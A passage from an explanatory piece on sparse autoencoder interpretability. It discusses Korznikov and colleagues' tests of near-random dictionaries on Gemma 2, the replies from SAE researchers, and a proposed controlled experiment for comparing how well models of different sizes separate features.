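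When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 percent of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, with one recovering only 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, which used the TopK rule, recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

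Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with some parts fixed at or near random values. One version froze the latents' directions. Another let each direction move, but only within 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). A third froze the encoder weights, which determine what activates each latent.

| Dictionary | Variation explained | Editing score |
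|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept within 37 degrees of a random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions frozen | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of dictionary. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one attribute of a subject and leave the others alone. For example, an edit might make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language Parisians speak. The dictionary with restricted directions did as well on this test as the fully trained one. On a test of how well short descriptions predict when latents are active, it scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. Even completely frozen directions were as good as trained ones in some settings for predicting a concept, such as the sentiment of a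 text, from a single latent. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders can reply that the near-random dictionaries are not that random, because their restricted directions can still learn a great deal. A direction that moves 37 degrees from its starting point can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it, while two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The dictionaries with completely frozen parts learned less and did clearly worse, leaving 40 percent or more of the variation unexplained instead of 15 percent.

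The artificial data may also be harder than real activations. The noise formula √(k/m) gives 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions. It would give 0.26 for the 160 active latents of a Gemma dictionary in 2,304 dimensions, if those latents corresponded to features. Korznikov and colleagues argue instead that their data are easier, because the features are independent. Either way, TopK succeeded on equally common features, which shows that some dictionaries can find the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

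Individual latents can be useful even if the dictionary is incomplete. Templeton and colleagues found that a random sample of latents was much easier to interpret than a random sample of neurons. They also had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about how John feels after he asks to be alone. Of the two latents with the greatest effect on the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy", one responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness. New training methods such as *Aligned Training* (2026) are designed to make latents more stable.

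These replies support using particular latents after testing what they do, but not comparing models by their number of latents, which would require the latents to match each model's features one to one.

### A fair comparison between model sizes

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train the models themselves. They would use the same method and the same text in the same order for every model, but tune the learning rate for each size. One series of models would vary only in width and another only in depth, and researchers would train each model from several random starts. They would compare the models both after the same number of tokens and at the same loss. Otherwise, a larger model could appear to separate features better only because it was further along in training.

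The training text would include invented concepts, so that researchers know what to look for. For example, they could describe thousands of imaginary animals, choosing the habitat, diet and colour of each at random so that no property predicts another. Each property would appear a fixed number of times, in varied wording. The *Hubble* experiments used a similar approach to study memorisation. Researchers should compare separation only for concepts that all the models have learned, because larger models also learn rarer concepts, which may be less separable and so lower the larger models' average.

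For each concept, researchers could then run all three tests of separability with a control for width. Sparse probes would choose from the same number of randomly sampled neurons in every model. The overlap between concept directions would be compared with the overlap that results from shuffling the labels. To test control, researchers would change one concept just enough to alter the model's answer about it by a fixed amount, and measure

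side effect on concept j = change in the answer about j / change in the answer about i

If chance overlap caused these side effects, they should halve when width quadruples, because typical overlap falls as 1/√m. A steeper fall would suggest that larger models also arrange their features better. If the side effects didn't fall, they would need another cause, such as relations the model has learned between concepts.

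Researchers should also measure the error in reading each concept in ordinary text, where many other features are active. The squared error should be roughly proportional to k/m, where k is the number of active features and m is the model's width. If side effects between pairs of features fell with width but the reading error stayed the same, the wider model would probably have more features active at once, and the error they added would have offset the improvement. Researchers could use this experiment to estimate how k grows with model size.

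Sparse autoencoders could supplement these tests if their dictionaries were comparable. The dictionaries should be of the same type, trained on the same text, and repeated with several random starts. For each model, researchers would increase the number of latents until the dictionaries matched in both sparsity and reconstruction error, because error may differ between models when the number of latents is the same. If large models have more active features, equal sparsity puts them at a disadvantage, so the comparison should cover several sparsity levels. It should also measure error by its effect on the model's predictions, since a small error in the vector can change them a lot.

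The planted concepts would then show what the dictionaries miss. Under Templeton and colleagues' rule, whether a concept gets its own latent depends on its frequency and the number of live latents. If a larger model's dictionary found rarer planted concepts with the same number of live latents, the model would probably represent them more distinctly. Partly frozen dictionaries would be a baseline, and changing each matching latent would show whether the model uses it.
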